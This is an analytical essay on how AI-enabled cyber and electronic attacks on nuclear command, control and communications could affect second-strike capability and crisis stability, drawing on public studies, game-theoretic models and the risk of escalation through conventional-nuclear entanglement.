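# Cyber and electronic attack on nuclear command, control and communications by a state that leads in AI

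## How an order to retaliate reaches the weapons

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and links through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond, and order their nuclear forces to act. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each needs some version of this system. The American one is by far the best documented. It consists of an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

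NC3 matters because nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate, and someone has to give the order. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Debates about it usually concern whether enough missiles would survive. But a surviving missile is useless if its crew never receives a valid order, so an attacker that cannot destroy every missile might hope to block the order instead. A newer worry is that artificial intelligence could make one state (the AI leader) so much better than a nuclear-armed rival (the laggard) at breaking into computer systems or disrupting radio links that it could block the rival's retaliation. Another question is what the laggard would do if it merely feared this.

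Every nuclear-armed state keeps secret the facts that would settle whether a cyber or electronic attack could block an order to retaliate. The general route of such an order is public, at least for the United States, and most of the argument depends on it.

### From satellite to launch key

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, gives NC3 five functions, quoted in Hays and Mineiro (2024), *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*: detecting and characterising an attack; adaptive planning, which includes building new strike options during a crisis; conferencing among decision-makers; receiving and executing the president's orders; and managing and directing the forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes a slightly different list of five from US military doctrine, which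 makes it clearer that managing the forces includes training, maintenance and logistics. An attacker can interfere with maintenance years before anyone gives an order.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what should happen if another country fires ballistic missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Within minutes, warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. About ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from, large ground radars should detect them too.

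The radars matter because American analysts want two kinds of evidence before they vouch for a warning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), an earlier edition of the same guide, this rule is known as dual phenomenology and requires the two sources to be independent and to work on different physical principles, as radar and infrared do.

Meanwhile, duty officers bring more and more senior people into a secure conference and, if the threat still appears real, connect the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect him immediately. The president can ask for advice, but he alone decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to a separate Congressional Research Service note on launch authority. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing secure communications equipment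 and a book of prepared strike options. Strategic Command can devise a new option on request, but in a crisis it would have time only for a small one.

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove his identity to officers in the Pentagon. This code does not unlock the weapons. The officers convert his order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, this step takes about one minute. The message then goes out by several routes at once. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists ultra-high-frequency radio, extremely-high-frequency satellite links, and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas.

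Crews who receive the message open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. In the missile fields, five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys. The missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine crew takes about 15 minutes to carry out the same process, which reportedly requires four people, including the captain.

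All this has to happen while the attacking missile is in flight, which takes around 30 minutes from Russia to the United States and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. If the president waits for radar to confirm an attack from Russia, a third of the flight time will already have passed.

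The chain also has backups. Hays and Mineiro describe an everyday network of offices and links and, beneath it, a "thin line" of survivable connections for use during a nuclear war. If the ground centres are lost, command can pass to aircraft, one of which can itself send launch commands to the silo missiles. An attacker that wrecked the everyday network but left the thin line working would reveal its intentions and gain very little.

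### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Under the always/never rule, nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use (positive control) and never work without his order (negative control). These two demands shape the whole design of the command system, but they conflict, because nearly everything that makes an unauthorised launch harder also adds a way for an authorised one to fail.

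The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, stop a thief or a rogue officer from using them. They also stop a crew without the unlocking codes from firing, and by Knight-Boyle's account those codes travel inside the message that carries the order. A crew that receives a garbled order, or one with the wrong authentication codes, is supposed to do nothing. That is the right response unless a real order was corrupted on the way. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reformers mostly worked on preventing unauthorized or mistaken launches, because they worried about rogue commanders and about mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. These safeguards would help an attacker trying to block retaliation, because they already favor not firing.

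The designers did include some safeguards against a blocked launch. Under the voting rule in the missile fields, three of the five crews in a squadron could refuse, or be dead, and the missiles would still launch. To prevent a launch, an attacker would therefore have to silence four of the five crews in every squadron, and then deal with the aircraft that can launch the missiles without them.

### Arrangements for delay and for silence

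Nuclear states have adopted three further arrangements against the possibility that the order comes too late or not at all.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. The aim is to retaliate before the attack destroys weapons and command posts, for example by launching missiles from silos that are expected to be hit in 20 minutes. Some American writers call this "launch under attack", while Hays uses that phrase for waiting until the first warheads have exploded. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack before retaliating.

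A country that launches on warning may be acting on a false alarm. A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false reports of a Soviet attack and led US forces to raise their alert. Critics of the option to launch on warning argue that without it a president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders answer that the president need not use it and that an enemy has to take it into account. Launching on warning requires more systems to work correctly in less time than any other form of retaliation, so it is the form that cyber or electronic interference could most easily disrupt. It is also the form in which interference could most easily cause an unnecessary launch.

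Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It covers the loss of the leader and cases where there is no time or no means to reach him. According to Hays, a general or admiral aboard the American airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground centres fail, under classified procedures for passing down command. Outsiders cannot tell how close this comes to predelegation in the strict sense. The drawback of predelegation is that more people hold the authority and could misjudge when to use it.

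In a fail-deadly system, such as the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter, losing contact with the leadership leads towards launch, whereas in most military arrangements it prevents launch. This allows retaliation even if the leadership and all its links are lost. An attacker that relied on cutting contact would therefore trigger the retaliation it wanted to prevent, and a power failure might also trigger it.

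Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's Trident missile submarines, telling them what to do if they lose all communications. This was among Keir Starmer's first tasks in office in July 2024. The letters partly resemble both predelegation and a fail-deadly system, because the instruction is written in advance and takes effect when communications are lost, but any launch still depends on the captain. The contents are secret, and a letter could tell the captain not to fire. An attacker that cut every link to London would still not have cancelled retaliation, because the captains would turn to instructions that the attacker could neither read nor change.

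The letters work only if the crew can fire without a code from ashore and the captain can tell whether the country has been destroyed or a transmitter has broken. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

### Four effects of an attack

People who talk about "taking down" a rival's NC3 tend to run together four effects that do quite different things to the chain.

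A country whose warning sensors have been blinded can no longer launch on warning, or at least not with any confidence. Blinding the sensors does not stop a country from retaliating if it is prepared to wait until nuclear weapons explode on its own territory, because the explosions show that it has been attacked.

Corrupting data is subtler, because sensors and screens keep working but show an attack that is not happening or fail to show one that is. The American requirement for two physically different sources makes this harder, since the attacker would have to falsify satellite and radar data so that they agreed. But corruption can do harm even when people suspect it. Knight-Boyle recalls the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, when a worker at an emergency agency pressed the wrong button and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. She asks whether, in a crisis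 with a nuclear rival, everyone would assume a mistake for that long, or whether some would wonder if the rival had got into the warning system.

Cutting the links between the leader and the forces is the most direct way to block an order. The leader can still learn of an attack and decide to retaliate, but cannot reach the forces. The parallel message routes exist to prevent this. Contact can also fail lower down, between a launch crew and its missiles, as happened by accident at an American base in 2010.

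If an attack disables the weapons, a valid order arrives but the missile does not fire. The attacker would need to affect launch equipment, guidance or warhead locks, which are spread across many sites and submarines.

Only cutting links and disabling weapons can block retaliation on their own. Blinding and corruption mostly delay it or create doubt, which could be enough only if a nuclear strike is already on its way to the silos. Corruption is more dangerous when the attacker alters the order itself or the codes that crews check it against. This has the same effect as cutting the link, except that the sender may not know it has happened.

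### Cyber attack, electronic attack and the air gap

An attacker could pursue any of these effects through cyber attack or electronic attack. Cyber attack means entering software and changing what it does. Electronic attack means using electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or damage equipment, which doesn't require access to software.

Cyber attack and jamming differ greatly in practice. A cyber attack needs a flaw and a way in, usually prepared well beforehand, and the defender may fix the flaw without knowing that anyone was relying on it. If the attack works, it can work on every machine that runs the same software. A jammer needs no preparation inside the target, but it needs power and a suitable position. The victim generally notices the jamming, and the effect ends when the transmitter stops or somebody destroys it. The effect can outlast the transmission if the energy is strong enough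 to burn out circuits. The electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion can do that, which is why the Pentagon shields its command aircraft against it. The satellites that carry many American nuclear messages also have protection against jamming. A lead in AI would seem to help more with cyber attack, which consists largely of finding flaws in code, than with jamming, which depends a good deal on power and distance.

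Defenders often reply that nuclear systems have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Knight-Boyle writes that older American NC3 was "largely invulnerable to cyberattack" because it had no internet connection. Hays says only that old analogue equipment reduces exposure to some kinds of cyber attack, which seems the safer wording. An air gap stops a stranger from reaching in over the internet, but it does not stop malicious code that arrives inside a new component, in a software update, on a maintenance device or with an insider. For that reason, Hays and Mineiro want the Pentagon to guard its supply chain as well as its networks. An air gap also does not stop electronic attack, because radio receivers are designed to accept signals from outside.

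The gap still hinders an attacker who has hidden code behind it, because the code normally cannot report back or take new instructions. It has to act at the right moment by itself, on equipment that may have changed since it was planted, and the attacker has no simple way to check that it is still there. It is uncertain how long American systems will keep this advantage. All three of these studies predict that replacing analogue equipment with digital networks will open new routes for attack.

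### Silo, road and sea

The amount of disruption an attacker needs depends a great deal on the kind of weapon at the end of the chain.

Missiles in silos have fixed, known positions, so they are the easiest to reach with an order and the easiest to destroy. An attacker needs to delay the order only briefly, because if it arrives half an hour late, there may be no missiles left to receive it. But the delay helps the attacker only if a strike destroys the silos in the meantime. Otherwise, the missiles can still receive the order once the links are restored.

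Road-mobile missiles, which Russia and China have and the United States does not, survive by leaving their bases and hiding. They therefore need an order to disperse and a later order to fire, and an attacker might gain more by delaying the first. Once the missiles are out, their crews rely on radio or satellite links that an enemy can try to jam, but the enemy also has to find them. Shanahan counts mobile launchers and submarines as the most survivable parts of a second-strike force, and he fears that AI could help a rival track them. Tracking is a separate danger from blocking their orders, although the two would work well together.

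Unlike a silo, a submarine at sea is very hard to find and comparatively hard to communicate with. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so the crew relies on very-low-frequency ones, which get through, and does not surface to listen because that would reveal the boat's position. Hays says that submarines face "persistent communication challenges" in combat, which an attacker could exploit to some degree. A submarine takes 15 minutes from order to launch, half the flight time of a missile from Russia, but this delay hardly matters because nobody knows where to aim at the boat. It can therefore wait for an order that fails to arrive at first, which a repaired transmitter or a surviving aircraft could send a day or a week later.

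To disable retaliation, an attack would have to block every route by which an order might reach any part of the force that could do unacceptable damage. The disruption might need to last only half an hour for silos under nuclear attack, but could need to last weeks for submarines. If the submarines carry letters of last resort, no duration is sufficient, because the silence itself may lead to a launch.

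Before starting a war, the attacker would need to be confident that all this would work. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of the three message routes that Hays names, and that the chances were independent. The chance of blocking all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the order would get through more than one time in four. If all three routes shared a single hidden flaw, the chance of blocking them all would rise to 90 per cent. The attacker would still be accepting a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation, based on an estimate it could not test.

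## Models of a secret ability to block retaliation

An attacker that could block its rival's order to retaliate would have a large military advantage, but could not easily use that advantage in a negotiation. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this combination makes nuclear war more likely. Their argument is mostly about what each government knows rather than computers. A theory of this kind can work out how two governments would probably behave if one of them had such an exploit (a working way to use a flaw in a computer system), but it cannot establish that the exploit exists.

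### Openness and secrecy

Gartzke and Lindsay start by noting that showing nuclear weapons to an enemy barely weakens them, which is unusual. Most weapons lose value once an opponent knows where they are and how they work, because the opponent can prepare a defence. But there is hardly any defence against nuclear missiles, and a single one that gets through can destroy a capital. So the Soviet Union, which kept most military matters secret, paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. Each superpower could roughly estimate the damage it would suffer in a war, and the two estimates matched.

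According to a common theory of why wars happen, it matters whether governments agree on the likely result of a war. War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Two governments that expect the same result can look for that settlement. Governments may miss it if each overrates its own chances, or if each expects the other to give way.

Exploits work only until the owner of the system learns of the flaw. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but by Gartzke and Lindsay's account defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. Attackers therefore face the cyber commitment problem, in which they cannot reveal a cyber capability to deter or coerce because the target could then repair the flaw. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the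 attacker has to reveal something to prove that it isn't bluffing. A threat detailed enough to be credible also tells the target what to fix. Conventional forces face a milder version of the problem. Japan could not have used its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the US fleet would have dispersed.

If an attacker secretly gets into a rival's NC3, the balance of power shifts without the target knowing. The attacker knows it need not back down, while the target, still sure of its missiles, thinks it can hold out too. Most earlier writers on the subject worried about an attack that the target notices, because the target might fire its weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the unnoticed attack more dangerous, since a target that discovers its weakness at least has a reason to compromise.

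Like any other way of delaying an order, the exploit helps only if the attacker also strikes the weapons. Discussing Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command, Gartzke and Lindsay add that the attacker would have only one chance, because a target that recovered would expect an attack and would have changed some of what the exploit relied on.

### A crisis in numbers

Gartzke and Lindsay make their case in words. The numbers below are purely illustrative and describe no real pair of countries.

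Suppose two nuclear states are in a crisis over territory that the attacker values at 100 units and the target values at 250. A country hit by a nuclear strike loses 1,000 units. Neither side intends to start a war, but the longer both refuse to give way, the higher the risk of one. If W is the value of the territory to a state, C the loss it expects in a war, and p the risk of war, then standing firm is worth (1 − p)W − pC and giving way is worth nothing. The highest risk worth running is therefore W / (W + C).

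The target expects to lose the full 1,000 in a war, so its limit is 250 / 1,250, or 20 per cent. It believes its retaliation is 99 per cent reliable and assumes the attacker agrees. In that case the attacker would expect to lose 990 and would run a risk of only 100 / 1,090, about 9 per cent. The target concludes that it can win by holding on until the risk passes 9 per cent.

But the attacker has a hidden exploit and believes that retaliation would work only 10 per cent of the time. It expects to lose 100, which puts its limit at 100 / 200, or 50 per cent. It knows that the target's limit is 20 per cent, so it too concludes that it can win by holding on.

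| What the two sides believe about retaliation | Attacker's limit | Target's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe it is 99% reliable | 9% | 20% | Attacker gives way early |
| Both believe it is 10% reliable | 50% | 20% | Target gives way early |
| Target believes 99%, attacker believes 10% | 50%, though the target thinks 9% | 20% | Both stand firm until the risk of war reaches 20% |

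If both sides held the same belief, even the one that favours the attacker, the crisis would end early. Because they disagree, they run a one-in-five risk of nuclear war over territory that neither thinks is worth a war.

The attacker could try to correct the target's belief by announcing that the target's missiles will not fire, but any bluffer could say the same. If the attacker demonstrates the flaw, the target repairs it, and retaliation is 99 per cent reliable again. The attacker's limit then drops back to 9 per cent, so it loses both the exploit and the territory.

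*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a break-even condition for a nuclear first strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the probability of disarming the rival, D is the damage if that fails, and I is a loss that the attacker suffers either way. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize would have to be worth 100,000 with a 1 per cent chance of disarming the rival, but only about 122 with a 90 per cent chance. The attacker in the example values the territory at 100, so it would risk stumbling into a war but would not start one deliberately unless its chance of disarming the rival were slightly higher, at 92 per cent.

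### If the target notices

Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible outcomes by whether the attacker got in, whether the target noticed, and whether the target could repair the damage.

| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | Heightened risk of war |
| Target believes it has found an intrusion that it cannot repair | Attacker can bluff, or target fires early | Attacker can coerce, or target fires early |
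| Target believes it has found and repaired an intrusion | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

The "no intrusion" column includes false alarms, because a target that watches its networks closely will sometimes detect an intrusion that never happened. A rival could encourage such mistakes on purpose. Repairing the networks does not restore the earlier calm, because the target now believes that its rival was preparing to disarm it.

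The exception to the cyber commitment problem is an intrusion that the target finds but cannot yet repair. The attacker can then reveal its advantage and demand concessions, but the advantage may not last long, and the target can repudiate any agreement once it has repaired its systems. The target might compromise if its government is cautious, or launch its weapons if its government is more desperate. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the pressure to launch to be greatest when the target has found only part of the intrusion and does not realise that it has already lost some of the weapons it is hurrying to use.

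Gartzke and Lindsay consider a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous pairing. The strong state can break into the weak one's nuclear command system and wants to in case deterrence fails, while the weak state is the least likely to notice. Two capable states are safer because each would probably detect the other's intrusions. If that is right, an AI lead that widens the gap in skill makes a pair of rivals more dangerous even if the leader has no aggressive plans. Allies can add to the danger, because a country that relies on another's nuclear protection might take risks without knowing that the protection has failed. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the overall risk of nuclear war as tiny and the increase from cyber operations as slight, though still notable given what a nuclear war would do.

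### Chicken with a hidden weapon

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a technical report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats this sort of crisis as a formal game. It starts with chicken, the standard model of nuclear brinkmanship, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It then adds uncertainty about whether one or both players have a left-of-launch capability, meaning a way to stop a missile before it is fired. The report presents the game as a first step towards fuller models of deterrence across different kinds of weapons.

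A simplified version of chicken can show how a hidden capability changes the game. It uses the textbook payoffs from *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) rather than the laboratory's. A driver gets 4 for holding course while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone, and 1 for a crash. If we treat these rankings as quantities, holding course is better only when the other driver is more likely than not to swerve.

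Suppose one state has a probability s of disabling its rival's weapons just before the crash. If both hold course, it now gets 4 with probability s and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3s. If it swerved instead, it would get 2. So when s is greater than one third, this state does better by standing firm whatever its rival does, even if the attempt to disable the weapons is more likely to fail than succeed.

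If the rival knows about the capability, it gives way, because the alternative is a crash. If it is unsure, its choice depends on how likely it thinks the capability is. Below one half, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither side would want to change alone) in which the rival stands firm, expecting an opponent without the capability to give way. It then crashes if the opponent has the capability. Above one half, the rival always gives way, even to opponents without the capability. If both states have a better than one-in-three chance of disabling the other first, both stand firm, and knowing about each other's capabilities does not help them.

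*A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) analyses a more complete version of chicken with pre-emptive cyber attacks on NC3 and reports the same pattern. When both players have advanced cyber capabilities, conflict is more likely regardless of what they know about each other. When only one player has them and both know it, the imbalance is stabilising. If the players are unsure, whether the imbalance stabilises or destabilises depends on their prior beliefs.

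"Stabilising" here means only that the players avoid a crash because the weaker one gives way. A government that expected to lose every crisis would not be reassured by this and would look for a way out that the game does not include.

### Sabotage that the target expects

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) instead models attacks that undermine the target's confidence. A state is pursuing a project, such as a nuclear programme, while a rival threatens it with sanctions. The state does not know its real chance of success and has to judge it from its results, which the rival can secretly make look worse. In the model the sabotage does no physical damage, and it succeeds if the engineers blame themselves and their leaders decide that the project isn't worth the sanctions.

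Without sabotage, the state gives up when its chance of success is lower than the cost of sanctions divided by the value of success. Suppose this ratio is 30 per cent, and sabotage makes every result look half as good as it really is. A state that suspects sabotage adjusts its results upward. In the formula that Vićić and colleagues derive, if the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is capable of sabotage, successful sabotage makes it abandon projects whose real chance of success is below about 55 per cent. That threshold falls to 40 per cent if the state puts the chance at 50 per cent, and to about 32 per cent if it puts the chance at 90 per cent. If the state is certain that its rival is capable of sabotage, the threshold is 30 per cent, the same as without sabotage.

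At that point the saboteur gains nothing from the operation, but if it stopped, the target would keep adjusting its results upward even though they were now accurate, and would become even bolder. A rival that never had the capability also suffers if the target suspects it. With suspicion at 50 per cent, a target whose results are accurate gives up only when its chance of success is below 20 per cent, so the threat of sanctions is weaker even though no sabotage has taken place.

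The model probably makes sabotage look somewhat too effective. Vićić and colleagues keep the target's suspicion at its starting level even after a poor result. But sabotage makes poor results more common, so a poor result is some evidence of sabotage. If all real chances of success were equally likely at the outset, a target that started with even odds of sabotage and took this into account would give up at 36 per cent instead of 40. The pattern would be the same, but the saboteur would benefit less. Their evidence is Stuxnet and North Korea's missile failures, which they present as illustrations, and they acknowledge that American sabotage of the North Korean missiles is unconfirmed.

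The sanctions model cannot be applied directly to NC3, because it reverses Gartzke and Lindsay's case. In the sanctions model the target keeps its capability but loses confidence in it, whereas in the NC3 case the target loses capability but remains confident. Suspicion therefore has opposite effects. A government that suspects sabotage of its test results decides that its weapons are better than they look, while one that suspects an intrusion into its launch network decides that they are worse. In both cases the attacker does best against a rival that suspects nothing, so it has good reason to hide even its general skill.

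### Where the assumptions are weak

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. In a real government, a small group inside an intelligence or military agency would know about the exploit, but the negotiators might not. A president who had never heard of it would bargain as though retaliation were 99 per cent reliable, and the extra danger would begin only when somebody briefed him, perhaps halfway through the crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay deliberately leave domestic politics and psychology out of their analysis. Yet they recommend that the president and the secretary of defense personally understand and authorise any cyber operation against NC3, which implies that this can't be taken for granted. On the target's side, a leader who decides to give way may not fully control the risk, because dispersed crews and commanders with predelegated authority might still act on what they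 can see.

The assumption that the attacker knows its chance of success seems weaker still. Engineers can test a nuclear weapon on a range or simulate it in detail, but Lindsay writes that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target. He also stresses how hard it is to get remote access to NC3 and control it covertly. In the first-strike calculation above, the difference between a 90 and a 92 per cent chance of success decided whether the attacker would start a war. No intelligence service could estimate an untested operation's reliability that precisely.

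An attacker that doubted its exploit would be much more careful. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the exploit reduces retaliation to 10 per cent reliability, and an even chance that some backup it has missed keeps reliability at 90 per cent. The average reliability is 50 per cent, so the attacker expects to lose 500 in a war and its limit is 100 / 600, about 17 per cent. That is below the target's 20 per cent, so the attacker gives way. The dangerous result therefore requires the attacker to have an exploit and be confident in it. Wargames are a better guide than theory to whether officials who hold an exploit would doubt it this much.

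Finally, the bargaining example assumes that the exploit stays hidden and working throughout the crisis. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) examines when an attacker should use an exploit that its rival might discover. Waiting gives the attacker time to develop the exploit and make it more valuable, but it also gives the rival more time to find and fix the flaw. An attacker that fears losing its exploit has a reason to act early in a crisis, when a settlement might still be possible.

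Whether the commitment problem applies also depends on how fast the target can repair its systems. In the example, the attacker's limit exceeds the target's only while retaliation is less than 40 per cent reliable. The attacker would therefore lose by revealing the exploit if the target could get above that level before the crisis ended; otherwise it would win, at least for the moment. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that the target may be unable to recover in time from some intrusions, for instance when the attacker has hidden a device in hardware that is hard to reach, or has several other ways in.

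### When the lead in AI is public

AI plays almost no part in these models. Vićić and colleagues only remark that progress in generative AI will probably make hidden, distorting attacks easier. But a large lead in AI changes one of the models' main assumptions, because other governments can see much of that lead. The laggard would know that its rival had become very good at finding flaws in software, but not whether the rival had found one in the laggard's own launch network.

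The nearest existing comparison is a reputation for cyber skill. Gartzke and Lindsay think that such a reputation can deter rivals in a general way. They think the United States probably benefited somewhat from the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's intelligence leaks, though US officials strongly objected to both. They also expect nuclear states to worry increasingly that a rival has compromised their systems, but still to underestimate their own vulnerability.

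The bargaining example suggests why general worry may not be enough to prevent a confrontation. If the AI leader persuades the laggard to lower its estimate of its own chance of retaliating from 99 to 60 per cent, the laggard will think that the leader expects to lose 600 and will run a risk of up to about 14 per cent. That is still below the laggard's own limit of 20 per cent, so it stands firm as before. It would give way only if its estimate fell below 40 per cent.

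The simplified game of chicken also suggests that a moderate AI lead could be more dangerous than an overwhelming one. As the lead grows, the leader becomes more likely to have the capability, and the laggard becomes more suspicious. While the laggard's suspicion is below one half, it may still stand firm, and crashes become more frequent because the capability is more often real. Once its suspicion passes one half, the laggard always gives way, so the crashes stop. The exact thresholds come from made-up payoffs and shouldn't be taken seriously, but Soper also finds that the effect of a one-sided advantage depends on what the other side believed beforehand. The introduction to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes existing accounts of when cyber operations cause nuclear instability as full of contradictions.

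A public lead in AI makes it easier for a state without an exploit to bluff that it has one. But the state cannot easily reassure anyone that it has none, because it cannot prove that it has not broken into a system. The laggard may therefore take precautions against a capability that does not exist.

A large enough lead in AI might remove the commitment problem. If AI let the leader find new flaws faster than the laggard could repair old ones, the leader could reveal one exploit to prove its skill and still threaten to use the rest. But the leader would also need access to isolated equipment, and a demonstration might persuade the laggard to stop trusting its digital systems and go back to older ones.

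The laggard can also change its command system before a crisis begins, an option that none of these games includes. Gartzke and Lindsay favour backup communication routes and varied equipment, so that one flaw cannot disable everything. They add that such measures deter an attacker only if it knows about them. The defender therefore has a disclosure problem too, because a government that describes its backup routes convincingly is also showing its rival what to attack. Disclosing predelegation or a fail-deadly system is less risky, because an attacker that believes in it gains little from learning how to cut the links. A frightened laggard therefore has some reason to choose the remedies most likely to cause a launch by mistake.

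## When conventional and nuclear command share the same networks

In the models of a hidden exploit, the attacker sets out to block its rival's retaliation. In a conventional war, a country could damage its rival's NC3 without that aim, because many of the satellites, radars and radio links that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones. Analysts call this sharing entanglement, and they also use the word when non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear systems. They worry about inadvertent escalation, in which conventional operations not meant as a nuclear provocation lead to nuclear use.

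James Acton (2018) applies this idea to command systems in *Escalation Through Entanglement*. He argues that each side in a war would have ordinary military reasons to attack the shared equipment, and that the victim could easily mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear one.

### What the two kinds of force share

Early-warning satellites usually sit in geostationary or highly elliptical orbits, where they can watch large parts of the earth at once, according to SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). The Pentagon built its first ones to spot Soviet intercontinental missiles. The later Space-Based Infrared System can also detect shorter-range "theater" missiles, as Stone explains in *Orbital Vigilance* (2022). The same satellite might therefore warn of a nuclear attack on Nebraska and a conventional attack on an airbase in Japan. America's PAVE PAWS ground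 radars, which date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, watched for a Soviet nuclear attack and now also track missiles for missile defence, according to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*.

American communications satellites also serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (2023) describes five Milstar satellites launched between 1994 and 2003 and six successors launched between 2010 and 2020. They send missile launch centres and submarines slow signals that can survive a nuclear war, and send conventionally armed ships and reconnaissance aircraft much faster signals. Destroying one satellite would probably harm both kinds of operation.

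Russia and China disclose less. Acton, Li and Zhao write in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) that Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, and that the Chinese system may contain dual-use parts. Some Chinese missile bases oversee both nuclear and conventional brigades, so the command equipment for both may be in the same place. The DF-26, a Chinese intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

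### Conventional reasons to attack

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attack" for a non-nuclear attack on shared command equipment meant only to weaken the enemy's conventional operations. It finds that China, Russia and the United States are all developing plans for conventional war that include such attacks.

China or Russia might attack American warning satellites to help conventional missiles get past American defences. The United States might attack Russian early-warning radars because these radars can help Russia target American satellites. NATO keeps few forces near the Baltic states, so Acton expects that in a war there the United States would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive.

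New weapons can make a purely nuclear system a target in conventional war, even if the system does not change. Long-range hypersonic gliders are largely invisible to early-warning radars, and satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. Acton therefore expected that deploying American conventional gliders would give Russian warning satellites a role in conventional war and give Washington a reason to attack them. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has also left the American system with fewer backups, so losing any one shared asset does more harm.

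### An attack on a warning satellite

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific. American satellites detect Chinese missile launches and alert the defences around American bases. China disables one of the satellites to get more missiles through.

Officials in Washington would also lose part of their warning of a nuclear attack. If enough satellites were disabled, only the radars would remain, which detect missiles later, and analysts would struggle to confirm an attack with both satellite and radar evidence. The United States could still ride out an attack and retaliate, but officials would have to work out why China had attacked the satellites. They might guess correctly, or they might wrongly conclude that China was disabling the defences that protect American cities against a limited nuclear strike. Acton calls this error "misinterpreted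 warning".

Even officials who guess correctly might feel pressed for time. The United States openly plans for damage limitation, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces so that fewer warheads can reach American territory. Finding mobile missiles takes good sensors. If the United States is losing those sensors, it may no longer be able to limit damage by the time the war turns nuclear. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

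Some invented numbers show how this changes the decision. Suppose a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of damage to the United States, or 600 if the United States attacked China's nuclear forces first while US sensors still worked. While the sensors are safe, the president loses nothing by waiting, because he can still order that attack later. Once they are about to fail, waiting risks the full 1,000. Attacking at once then looks better if he thinks nuclear war is more than 60 per cent likely otherwise.

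In a preface he added after publication, Acton stresses that damage limitation would almost certainly fail, because Russia and China would keep their second-strike capability. If attacking first saved only 50 units instead of 400, the threshold would be 95 per cent. Much of the danger therefore comes from leaders overrating damage limitation, and Acton thinks political leaders might not know how poor an option it is.

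The United States would be more likely to respond with something short of nuclear use. Acton and colleagues suggest that it might issue nuclear threats or strike the anti-satellite weapons that threaten its remaining satellites, possibly deeper inside China than it had struck before. China might then fear for its nuclear forces and move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. The United States could mistake this for preparation to launch them.

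A war with Russia could become dangerous faster, because Russia has the option of launching on warning. Acton and colleagues think that if the United States attacked Russian warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles. This would let it fire at very short notice if its radars then detected an attack or were destroyed. In extreme circumstances, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

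### Spying or preparation for sabotage

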